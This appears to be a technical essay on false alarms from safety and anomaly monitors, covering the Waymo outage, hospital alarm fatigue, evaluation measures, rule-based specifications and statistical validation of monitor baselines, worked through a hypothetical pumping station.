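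Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the cars drove on by themselves, which suggests that most of the stops were unnecessary in hindsight. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as traffic jams and erratic drivers. Even if all the stops had been at dark traffic signals, the cars would have crossed more than four dark signals for each long stop, so the result would have been hard to foresee from an average over crossings.

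SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. In at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes to reach the company, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis blocked others, so workers may have needed to free them in a particular order.

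A simple model shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote workers, who can each answer two requests a minute. If each car sends one request per 100 minutes of driving, the workers receive about eight requests a minute and can answer 20. If a power cut raises this to one request per ten minutes of driving, 800 moving cars would send 80 a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the fleet would settle at about 200 cars driving and 600 waiting about half an hour each. The figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.

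Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That seems right insofar as it was reasonable for any single car to request help. But the designers of the check could have foreseen that a power cut would make many cars request it at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote operations.

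Waymo has not said whether a learned score or a fixed rule triggers the requests. It now has alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that the cars send requests less often.

If a company copies one monitor to many machines, a false positive could stop many of them at once. If 800 machines each had an independent 1% chance of stopping in a given hour, about eight would stop on average, and more than 20 would almost never stop in the same hour. But if they share a baseline that omits a valid operating regime, and all enter that regime in the same hour, all 800 may stop.

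### Alarms that people stop answering

Frequent false positives also change how people respond to correct alarms. Researchers have studied this effect, called alarm fatigue, most closely in hospitals. Bedside monitors there are mainly rule-based and sound when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a set limit.

In a 2017 study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital. In 551 hours of video, the monitors of 100 patients produced 11,745 alarms, only 50 of which required action. The nurses' adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. In an earlier study, the same team found that nurses responded more slowly when there had been more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours.

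When fewer than one alarm in 200 matters, a nurse who finishes treating another patient before responding is usually making the right choice. The nurses had learned which alarms to take seriously, and they responded to those for lethal arrhythmias in about a minute. The risk is that a real emergency will set off an alarm they have learned to take less seriously.

When a monitor relies on people to act, its useful detection rate is the share of hazards it detects multiplied by the share of the resulting alarms that people answer in time. If it detects 95% of hazards but people answer only half of those alarms in time, they act on 47.5% of hazards in time. If it detects 80% and people answer 90% of the alarms in time, they act on 72%.

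People can also switch a monitor off. If the pumping station's operators disable theirs for each flush, they lose protection for only 3.6 hours a month, but if they once forget to turn it back on for a week, they lose it for 23% of the month. The US braking standard guards against this by barring carmakers from offering drivers a general off switch, although they may allow the system to turn off in certain modes, such as towing. When the car is restarted, the system must return to its default setting in nearly all cases. These rules also leave drivers with little recourse if their car often brakes unnecessarily.

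### Scoring the whole system

Detection rates and false-positive rates do not capture these effects, because they count an alarm as right or wrong without considering what follows. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that do, each averaged over the situations that the system is likely to meet:

safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

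residual hazard = safety with a perfect component − safety with the monitor

availability cost = useful work without the monitor − useful work with it

The "component" is the part that the monitor supervises, such as a pedestrian detector. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. If false interventions do more harm than the monitor prevents, the safety gain is negative and the residual hazard is larger than the hazard without the monitor.

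Guerin and colleagues tested a rule-based monitor on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. It stopped the car when image contrast was too low or when detected objects appeared too suddenly. They also tested a partly learned monitor for a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. This monitor uses a neural network to re-examine each candidate landing zone in higher resolution, and it rejects zones that contain a road or a building. They scored each monitor first as an ordinary detector of errors and then by what happened to the car or drone.

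| System | Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Errors on single landing zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not scored |
| Drone | The landing zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not scored |

As an error detector, the car's monitor removed 76% of the hazard with little downside. In the simulated drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The main reason for the difference is that a false alarm on one image counts as a single error when the monitor is scored as a detector, but stops the car for the rest of the run in the simulation. The simulation therefore overstates the lost driving time, since a real car could drive on after a false stop. However, it counted only collisions with the pedestrian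 and left out any rear-end crashes that false stops might cause, so the safety gain in real traffic could be lower.

The share of the hazard removed by the drone's monitor fell from 81% to 34%. When the monitor rejects every candidate landing zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a safe zone can therefore bring the drone down on a road, and Guerin and colleagues note that the safety gain was sometimes negative.

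Later studies, including Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, have adopted the three measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applied them to a learned monitor for a car's perception system. Dario and colleagues simplified the measures to the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, the share it accepts and the share of safe images it rejects. The simplified versions are easier to calculate, but they leave out what happens after a rejection, so the safety gain can no longer be negative.

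A monitor with better detection can be more dangerous, as a made-up fleet of trucks shows. Without a monitor, the fleet would have 100 crashes a year. In the same year, it also passes through a million valid situations in which a monitor might brake by mistake. In this example, braking always prevents a real crash, and one false stop in ten causes a rear-end crash.

| Monitor | Crashes prevented | False stops | Crashes from false stops | Total crashes | Safety gain |
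|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Detects 95%, false-positive rate 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 100 | 105 | −5 |
| Detects 70%, false-positive rate 0.005% | 70 | 50 | 5 | 35 | 65 |

The first monitor has the better detection rate, and its false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds low, yet the fleet would be safer without it. In general, a monitor reduces the number of crashes only if

correct interventions × r > false interventions × c

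where r is the chance that a correct intervention prevents a crash and c is the chance that a false one causes a crash. With r equal to 1, the first monitor breaks even when c is 9.5%.

Real values of c are hard to find. Crashes appear in 7% of the Daimler reports, but drivers are much more likely to report false braking that ended in a crash, so the true share is probably far lower. There were no crashes among the 25,900 Tesla cars with reports of milder braking. If we count each of those reports as one event, c is unlikely to be above about 0.01%. At that value, the first monitor's 1,000 false stops would add 0.1 crashes a year, and that monitor would be the safer of the two, with about 5 crashes a year against 30. Which monitor is better can therefore depend on how hard the trucks brake and how closely other drivers follow them.

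## Refining the specification of valid operation

A learned baseline is an unwritten specification that allows whatever resembles the recordings, so a flush violates it if the recordings contain nothing similar. Engineers can prevent many false interventions by making parts of this specification explicit. They can add context, such as the mode that operators have commanded, or specify the hazard they want to avoid instead of flagging whatever is unusual. They can also add or correct a clause whenever a review finds that an alarm was false.

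### Adding the commanded mode

The pumping station's monitor starts with its old rule about flow, in litres per second:

alarm if |flow − 40| / 1 > 5

Suppose the engineers connect the flush command, the signal that operators use to start a flush, to the monitor as a further input. The new rule is

expected flow = 60 if the flush command is on, 40 if it is off

alarm if |flow − expected flow| / 1 > 5, or if the command has been on for more than 4 hours

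The monitor skips the first minute after the command changes, because the pumps need time to change speed.

| Situation | Flow | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 40 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Commanded flush lasting 3.6 hours | 60 | Alarm | No alarm |
| Two pumps run without a command | 60 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Commanded flush runs past 4 hours | 60 | Alarm from the start | Alarm at 4 hours |
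| One pump jams during a commanded flush | 40 | Alarm stops when the pump jams | Alarm |
| Second pump fails to start when commanded | 40 | No alarm | Alarm |

The new rule eliminates the twelve false alarms a year but still raises an alarm when a flush runs too long or nobody commanded it. It also catches two faults that the old rule missed, because a flow of 40 is wrong when two pumps should be running. The engineers need very little data, since they can take the expected flow of 60 from one recorded flush or calculate it from the pumps' data sheets, but a tolerance set this way has no statistical guarantee.

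The command matters most when the readings alone are not enough to distinguish valid from abnormal operation, as with commanded and uncommanded resets on a spacecraft. Likewise, a scheduled backup can load a server as heavily as an attack, and the difference may appear only in the event log. *Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,252 such cases, with 28 kinds of anomaly and 16 kinds of "deceptive normal" operation, in which the measurements look anomalous but the log explains them. Conventional machine-learning detectors did poorly on it, and so did a language model that was simply given both the measurements and the log.

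Zou and colleagues' own system did better. One language model checks the measurements, and a second analyzes the log only if the first detects an anomaly. A third combines their reports and names a scenario, which a rule-based check accepts only if it fits both the measurements and the log entries. However, a language model generated the benchmark's measurements and logs, and by design the log contains an explanation for every deceptive case, which is often not true of real logs.

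### An AI agent and its behavioural twin

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows how much one piece of context can matter. Canale and Soulis wanted to find AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. Such an agent keeps a connection open to a language model and runs commands through a shell, a program that executes typed instructions. Ordinary automation scripts also keep connections open and run commands.

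Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically but differ in identity, which includes the identity of the remote service they contact. If β(p) stands for everything observable about how program p behaves, and a detector f uses only β, then

β(a) = β(b) implies f(a) = f(b)

If an agent and an ordinary script look identical to the detector, it must either miss the agent or flag the script. The same limit applies when valid and faulty resets produce identical telemetry.

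Canale and Soulis tested the argument with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. The agents were scripts that contacted a real AI service every few seconds with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell. Three of the harmless workloads were twins that ran the same scripts but contacted an ordinary service, such as a public index of Python packages. Two behavioural rules flagged programs that had an encrypted web connection and a shell running under them; one rule applied only to programs that run scripts. Both rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. One caught 9 of the 12 agents and the other caught 10. Their detector also checks whether the remote service is on a list of known AI services. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and caught all 12 agents in most of its runs.

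The test used hand-written rules rather than learned baselines and ran on one computer, so its error rates are weak evidence about other settings. Canale and Soulis also acknowledge that a richer behavioural detector might separate real agents from real scripts, for example by the timing with which a model's answer arrives. But the service's identity can often be read directly, which is much easier than inferring it from behaviour.

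Context has to be available at the right moment, though. For services that share their network addresses with unrelated sites, the detector could identify the connection only while the computer still had the service's name stored, usually a few minutes at most. When an agent connected only intermittently, the detector reported it in just 15 of 40 scans.

### Stating the hazard

Engineers can describe what they want to prevent instead of listing valid modes. At the pumping station, one rule would raise an alarm if a pump's motor is on but that pump's flow stays below 10 litres per second for 30 seconds, and another would raise one if the sump is about to overflow. A flush triggers neither rule, even if the engineers didn't consider flushing when they wrote them. The same is true of other safe regimes missing from the recordings.

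Rules of this kind often depend on duration and order, which ordinary language can leave vague. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about signals over time. Its operator G means "at all times", and F with a time range means "at some moment within this range from now". The limit on the length of a flush becomes

G( two pumps running → F[0, 4 h] at most one pump running )

This formula means that whenever two pumps are running, there is some moment within the next four hours when at most one is running. Software can check the formula against live readings and, for a condition with a numerical limit, calculate the margin by which the readings satisfy it.

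In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues built monitors from such formulas for two systems. One is an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and controls an insulin pump. The other is a driving system that keeps its distance from the car ahead.

The researchers began with a hazard analysis. They listed the accidents to prevent, went through combinations of system state and control action, and kept those that could lead to an accident. This produced 12 rules for the artificial pancreas and 6 for the car. One driving rule applies when the headway (the distance to the car ahead divided by the car's own speed) is below a limit, the gap is closing at a growing speed, and the controller is not braking. The hazards also include stopping with no vehicle ahead, so the specification treats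 needless braking as dangerous in itself.

The rules start without numerical limits. To set them, Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the control software in simulation, for example by freezing an input or forcing it to its maximum, and collected the runs that ended in a hazard. An optimiser then made each limit as tight as possible while the rule still covered those runs.

They compared these monitors with several others. A guideline monitor raises an alarm when glucose leaves the range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre, changes sharply or stays near an extreme for too long. A predictive monitor uses a physical model. For the car, it raises an alarm if the car would brake at 3 metres per second squared for at least a second. They also trained a neural network on labelled safe and hazardous runs. The main measure was F1, which weighs precision and recall equally:

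F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the results for the car and for one of the two patient simulators.

| System | Monitor | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | Guideline | 2% | 32% | 0.72 |
| Pancreas | Predictive model | 2% | 34% | 0.71 |
| Pancreas | Neural network | 4% | 6% | 0.81 |
| Pancreas | Hazard rules, limits not fitted | 1% | 30% | 0.81 |
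| Pancreas | Hazard rules, fitted limits | 1% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Car | Predictive model | 1% | 90% | 0.17 |
| Car | Neural network | 1% | under 1% | 0.99 |
| Car | Hazard rules, limits not fitted | 29% | 12% | 0.66 |
| Car | Hazard rules, fitted limits | under 1% | 5% | 0.97 |

Zhou and colleagues report a gain of up to 4.7 times in F1, from 0.17 to 0.97 on the car. This is weak evidence about false positives, because the predictive monitor raised few false alarms there and its score was low because it missed 90% of the hazards. The neural network did slightly better than the fitted rules on the car. In the other patient simulator, the predictive monitor had an F1 of 0.96 and the fitted rules 0.97.

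On the car, fitting the limits cut the false-positive rate from 29% to under 1% with the same set of rules. A rule can therefore describe a hazard correctly and still cause many false alarms if its limits are wrong. When Zhou and colleagues fitted the pancreas limits to fault-free runs only, the monitor missed 27% of hazards. Limits fitted to other patients gave a false-positive rate of 8%, compared with 1% for limits fitted to the same patient. The team also trained a network to predict how soon a hazard would follow an alarm. Discarding the alarms with a long predicted delay cut the false-positive rate by a further 44% to 62%.

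So the limits are a small learned baseline within the explicit rules, and gaps in the data also affect them. The simulated patients ate dinner and went to sleep without exercising or eating again, so those runs did not test the limits in other valid states. F1 was 0.86 on six months of records from 168 patients in a clinical trial. Hazards occurred in 34% to 40% of the simulations but are much rarer in real use, where the same error rates would give lower precision and F1.

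### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

Stating the hazard also changes how engineers judge a monitor. Guérin and colleagues want monitors judged by the wrong outputs they catch. In 2022, they measured how far this goal differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs. They tested two image classifiers on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, including new kinds of object, altered pictures and images manipulated by an attacker. They simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one.

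Even this ideal detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, because the classifiers also misclassified some familiar images. It missed more on altered and manipulated images, and it rejected many of these images that had been classified correctly. Better novelty detection could not remove those false positives, because the detector already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly.

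Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on the goal. The monitor that caught the largest share of wrong outputs did not stand out when they scored it on unfamiliar images. They suggest improving the baseline by leaving out training images that the classifier gets wrong. For one monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%.

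*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later study of how to choose thresholds, uses the same standard. It counts a rejection as correct only if the classifier was wrong about the image, even when the image is unlike anything in the training data.

Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, give a reason to keep watching for unfamiliar states as well. They propose a separate model for each regime, with a declared range of conditions in which engineers have tested it. If no model fits the current readings, a separate alarm reports a gap in coverage. Engineers then know that their test results may not apply, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

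The two positions are compatible if the alarms have different consequences. An unfamiliar state is a good reason to ask an engineer to look, but weak evidence that the system is in danger. Guérin and colleagues' standard is better for a monitor that can stop the pumps, because a needless stop does the same harm however unusual the flush was. To apply that standard at a pumping station, someone first has to define what counts as a wrong output, and a list of hazards provides that definition.

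### Rules that software derives from recordings

Writing a specification by hand takes time, and some of that work can be automatic. In *GeCos Replacing Experts*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2025) present GeCo, an intrusion detector for industrial plants that turns recordings of normal operation into equations an engineer can read. For each sensor, it tries many short equations that predict the next value from the current one and up to three other signals. It fits each by least squares and keeps the one with the smallest error. For a water tank, it found

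next level = level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

This is the tank's water balance, with a small correction for noise. GeCo then accumulates the prediction errors over time:

new total = max(0, old total + |error| − allowance)

The allowance is the average training error plus one standard deviation. GeCo raises an alarm when the total exceeds the highest value from the recordings multiplied by a safety factor. Wolsing and colleagues suggest starting with a factor of about 1.5.

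An equation like this can remain true in a regime that is missing from the recordings. At the pumping station, two pumps lower the sump faster than one, but the change in level still equals inflow minus outflow. A monitor that checks this balance would therefore accept a flush even if the recordings contain none, whereas one that checks a range of flows would not. But not every fitted equation reflects physics. GeCo also fits one for the flow itself, which may fail when the second pump starts if that pump never ran in the recordings. The water balance also holds during a flush that nobody commanded, so the monitor still needs the command as an input.

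Wolsing and colleagues found that GeCo detected 86% of the attacks on SWaT, the water-treatment testbed, with four false alarms, while rules that experts had written for the same plant detected 53% with three. They had collected 63 expert rules but dropped 14 as duplicates and 16 because they raised too many false alarms, so explicit rules from experts can evidently be wrong about valid operation too. GeCo raised no false alarms on two other testbeds and eight on a third, although they chose its alarm settings separately for each. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, GeCo also flagged far fewer normal SWaT readings than four other detectors.

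Other tools recover the controller's logic instead of the physics. *SRLR* (2025) derived 15 rules from SWaT that held throughout the training data, and it uses them to work out what each pump and valve should do. *Trace2ST* (2026) reconstructs a control program from recordings of its inputs and outputs. On a testbed in which real controllers run a partly simulated plant, the reconstructed program almost exactly matched the commands to a pump and a valve in new data. The largest mismatch occurred during an attack that ran the pump when the program would have kept it off. An uncommanded flush would also produce a mismatch, but so would a commanded one if the recordings contained no flush and the inputs did not include the command.

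Derived rules can also allow too much. *Can process mining help in anomaly-based intrusion detection?* (2022) examines models of network connections that software builds from a few recorded examples. A good model should accept normal sequences missing from those examples, and the paper tests this with rare but legitimate connections. The paper also finds that such models commonly accept endless loops, which they should reject.

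### Correcting a rule after a false positive

Even a careful specification will miss some valid states, and engineers often discover them through false alarms. Suppose a storm fills the sump so fast that the controller automatically starts the second pump. The monitor raises an alarm because the flush command is off. An engineer could add "two pumps may run at any time", which would prevent this false alarm but also stop the monitor from detecting an uncommanded flush. A better clause is "two pumps may run if the flush command is on or the sump is above its high mark", because it includes the condition that made the storm response valid.

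An early version of Canale and Soulis's detector flagged a harmless script because the script had inherited a setting that contains the address of an AI service. Any program on a computer with that setting could have set off the same alarm. Canale and Soulis changed the rule to require a connection to the service and to ignore inherited settings. This fixed the false alarm, but the detector can now miss an agent that reaches its AI service through such a setting, unless it identifies the connection in some other way. They also point out that the script is no longer a fair test, because they changed the rule after seeing the detector flag it.

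The reviewer has to judge the alarm correctly, and readable rules help. Wolsing and colleagues showed six engineers GeCo's alarms for three attacks and one false positive. The engineers misread only one of the 18 attack cases. Three recognised the false positive, and two others could not find an attack in it. None of them worked at the plant, so its own operators might do better. But if a reviewer mistakes a fault for valid operation and writes an exception for it, the monitor will no longer flag that fault, just as if it had been in the training recordings.

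### Accumulating exceptions, wrong modes and missing hazards

Each correction may be reasonable by itself, but together they can become hard to check. If ten conditions can each be on or off, such as a flush, a storm or generator power, the station has 1,024 possible combinations, and its engineers will have tested only a few. Rules also become outdated. Canale and Soulis's detector reported traces of a program that was not installed, because another product had started using the same folder.

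To limit this growth, Spotorno and colleagues propose that engineers add a new model only if held-out data show that the existing ones are not accurate enough and that the new one helps. They warn against giving a regime its own model just because it has a name. Their paper does not test the design, but the same principle suits written exceptions. For example, if the station's ordinary flush rule already fits a flush under generator power, that combination needs no separate clause.

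A declared mode can also hide a real fault. The crudest way to handle flushes is to mute the monitor while the command is on, which removes the same twelve false alarms a year but leaves a jammed pump undetected until the flush ends. Changing the expected flow instead lets the monitor detect the jam during the flush, but it does not help if the command itself is wrong. If a software fault makes the controller start a flush every night, the controller also switches on the flush command, so each flush looks valid to the monitor. The engineers can guard against this by comparing the command with a maintenance schedule on a separate system, or by adding a rule that allows only one flush in 25 days. A monitor that has to infer the mode from the readings can choose the wrong one, and Spotorno and colleagues treat this choice as needing its own tests.

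The most serious objection to explicit rules is that they detect only the hazards they list. Zhou and colleagues simulated attackers who knew the rules and interfered only when no rule applied. With the fitted limits, none of these attacks caused a hazard. On the car, however, some succeeded when the headway limits were below one second. Zhou and colleagues note that an attacker could succeed in the same way by finding a hazardous situation missing from the rules. Canale and Soulis's detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay, although both behavioural rules caught it.

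At the pumping station, a rule about blocked pumps would miss a partial clog that cuts the flow from 40 to 34 litres per second, but the original anomaly score would be 6 and raise an alarm. The engineers therefore have a reason to keep the score alongside the hazard rules. However, if the score can still shut down the pumps, the next valid state that nobody has described will cause another false intervention.

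## Validating the baseline before the monitor may intervene

Before engineers let an anomaly monitor stop a pump, they can measure how often it flags valid operation, starting with the easiest checks. They list the valid regimes and count the recordings of each, test the monitor on data recorded after the training period, and leave one regime at a time out of the training data to see whether the monitor flags it. They then run the monitor on the live system without letting it act, and calculate the false-positive rate for each regime.

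### Listing the regimes and counting the recordings

The list of regimes should come from operators, maintenance schedules and the control program, because engineers cannot find a regime in a recording that doesn't include it. The engineers then count the separate episodes of each regime. A flush counts as one episode, even though it contains 12,960 readings.

Software can help count how often each kind of operation appears in the baseline. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) studied a test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The study's software split the facility's telemetry wherever sensor behaviour changed, grouped similar segments, and labelled each group as steady running, a transition, start-up, shutdown or trouble. Of 2,796 labelled segments, 96.4% were steady running and 3.4% were transitions. None were start-ups or shutdowns, so these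 recordings could not be used to predict how a monitor would treat the facility's next start-up.

### Estimating the share of unseen regimes

Some regimes will be missing from both the list and the recordings. Engineers can still estimate how often such regimes occur, using the kinds of episode that appeared only once. Suppose they have recorded 1,000 episodes, and 12 kinds of episode appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes, is

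share of future episodes that will be of unseen kinds ≈ 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

Of the 1,000 recorded episodes, 12 were the only examples of their kind. If one episode is removed at random, the chance that the other 999 include none of its kind is therefore 12 in 1,000. The next episode at the station is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so at this rate a new kind should turn up about once every 83 episodes.

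*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of generated inputs. The "kinds" are the different paths an input can take through the code. In one week, a fuzzer ran 973 million inputs through an image library and found 5,392 paths. A related formula, which also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice, estimated the total at 5,408. None of the inputs crashed the library, so any remaining crash must come from a kind of input the fuzzer had not yet tried. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Similarly, 1.2% is an upper limit on the share of episodes at the station that cause a false positive because their kind is new. It does not cover false positives in known regimes.

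The estimate assumes that each episode belongs to one kind and that the probabilities stay the same. Böhme adds that it covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate. A thousand episodes from a dry summer therefore provide little evidence about winter, and none about operation after the station gets a new pump. Changing probabilities are a problem in fuzzing too, because many fuzzers use earlier results to choose new inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) develops new estimates for this case.

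Engineers also need to count new episodes rather than new features. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose 100th test run enters a long, unexplored branch, raising the number of code elements seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. The ordinary estimate divides that number by the 100 runs and gets 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of the ordinary estimate's. At the station, a test of the backup generator might bring a new voltage, a new pump speed and a new valve position, but it would still count as one new episode.

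The hardest choice is how finely to divide the episodes into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to states that appear only a few times in a data set. In recordings from wearable motion sensors, they split 14 activities into 78 states by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, and the share of data in rarely recorded states rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five recordings. They found about the same share in a set of 275 hospital admissions and conclude that the problem is general. The match may have more to do with how finely they divided two small data sets. Engineers at the station could raise their own figure towards 100% by treating every slightly different flush as a new kind. It is more useful to separate two episodes only if the difference could plausibly change the anomaly score.

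### Testing on later data

If software splits readings into training and test sets at random, nearly every test reading will have been taken a second or two after a training reading, and a single recorded flush will end up in both sets. A baseline that compares new readings with similar past ones will accept the flush's test readings, but that result doesn't show how it will treat next month's flush. Engineers can avoid the problem by fitting the baseline to the earliest recordings, setting the threshold on later ones and testing on the latest.

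In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) compared random and chronological splits of training and test data from a printing program. They recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers at MIT over two weeks, and flagged sequences of system calls that differed enough from those in the training jobs. Training on 700 randomly chosen jobs produced about one false positive per 100 jobs, while training on the first 700 produced six in the remaining 2,066, or about one per 340.

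Splitting the data by time can give a better or worse result than splitting it at random. Its advantage is that the monitor receives the data in the same order as it would in use. But if the test period contains no storms, the test doesn't measure how the monitor performs during storms.

### Leaving out a whole regime

Engineers can test how the monitor responds to a valid regime that is absent from its training and calibration data by holding out each recorded regime in turn. They first remove every flush from both datasets, refit the baseline and the threshold, and run the monitor on the flushes. Then they restore the flushes and repeat the process for storms, generator tests and every other recorded regime.

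This check can separate two baselines that look equally good in steady running. For example, a learned range of flows rejects an unrecorded flush, while the sump's water balance accepts it. Engineers cannot assume that a baseline will accept valid operation missing from the records. Some versions of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant often used to compare detectors, have several modes of operation. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that a detector trained in one mode should ideally work in the others, but is not guaranteed to.

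The result can be combined with the Good-Turing estimate. If the monitor flags eight of ten regimes when they are left out, and 1.2% of future episodes will be of unseen kinds, then unseen kinds alone should cause false alarms in about

80% × 1.2% ≈ 1%

of episodes. This may be too low, because engineers can leave out only regimes that were common enough to be recorded. The ones they have never seen may be stranger.

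### Unlucky calibration sets

A conformal threshold keeps to its false-alarm budget on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have recorded, but they have only one. Suppose they record 99 valid runs and set the threshold at the highest score. The expected false-positive rate is 1%. However, the true rate exceeds 2% if none of the 99 runs came from the highest-scoring 2% of valid runs, and the probability of that is

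0.98⁹⁹ ≈ 13.5%

So about one team in seven would get more than twice the intended rate, and they could not tell this from the calibration data.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general result for independent runs. For a budget a and n calibration runs, the true rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about

√(a(1 − a) / (n + 2))

With a false-positive budget of 1% and 99 calibration runs, the true false-positive rate has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across calibration sets, as large as the budget. With 999 runs, the standard deviation is 0.3 points, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 2% falls to about 0.5%. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), 1,000 runs are enough for most purposes.

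Engineers can also choose a confidence level first and calculate how many runs they need, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes. If they set the threshold at the highest score from 299 runs, they can be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is at most 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The expected false-positive rate is then only 0.33%, but the higher threshold means the monitor will miss more faults than one set to allow the full 1%.

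### Running the monitor silently

In a silent run, the monitor watches the live system and logs every intervention it would have made, but it cannot control the pumps. The run exposes it to late or missing readings and to operating regimes that nobody thought to list. Someone then has to find out what was happening at the time of each alarm.

Suppose the monitor raises no false alarm in 300 independent valid runs. If its true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be

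0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If 300 runs produce no false alarms, the engineers can be about 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 1%. They can estimate this limit with the rule of three, by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs. A single false alarm in the 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the engineers would then need 473 runs in total, with no further false alarms, to bring it back to 1%.

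The same rule limits how common a missing regime can be. If 300 independent days contain no generator test, the engineers can be 95% confident that such tests happen on at most about 1% of days. If ten regimes on their list are missing, they need a wider limit to be confident about all ten at once. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives a simple correction, which here comes to

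−ln(0.05 / 10) / 300 ≈ 1.8%

of days for each regime.

Three hundred consecutive sensor readings do not count as 300 runs. At one reading per second, they cover five minutes, and each reading closely resembles the one before. When neighbouring readings have a correlation of ρ that fades steadily with time, n readings contain about as much information about the average as

n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.99, a whole day's 86,400 readings are worth about 434. Even that is too generous for judging how the monitor treats a regime. If all 12,960 readings of a flush stay below the threshold, the engineers have learned that the monitor accepts one flush. A better unit is a whole flush, a day or a print job, though even days are not fully independent if they belong to the same wet week.

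Hofmeyr and colleagues' experiment was close to a silent run, because they recorded ordinary work at MIT and the alarms had no effect on it. Doubling the training data from 700 to 1,400 randomly chosen jobs cut false positives from two a day to one. They also investigated several alarms and traced one to a computer that lacked a file it needed to reach the printer, and another to a job so large that it filled the disk. Both were real problems that an administrator would want to fix. Three of the six false positives in the test by time came from the missing file, which left three genuine errors.

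They also recorded the same program at the University of New Mexico. Only 40% of the sequences in New Mexico's baseline also appeared in MIT's. A run without alarms at one site is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor will behave at another, even if both use the same software.

### Reporting each regime separately

Suppose the pumping station's monitor runs silently for a year and raises five false alarms, each on a different day. The engineers sort the days by regime and calculate the highest false-positive rate that is compatible with each result at 95% confidence:

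| Regime | Days | Days with a false alarm | Observed rate | Rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 340 | 2 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Flush | 12 | 0 | 0% | 22% |
| Storm | 9 | 3 | 33% | 66% |
| Generator test | 4 | 0 | 0% | 53% |
| All days | 365 | 5 | 1.4% | 2.9% |

The overall rate of 1.4% hides a serious problem with storms. The last column also shows that a record with no false alarms is weak evidence when a regime is rare. It would take 59 flushes without a false alarm, or almost five years, to put an upper bound of 5% on the false-alarm rate for flushes.

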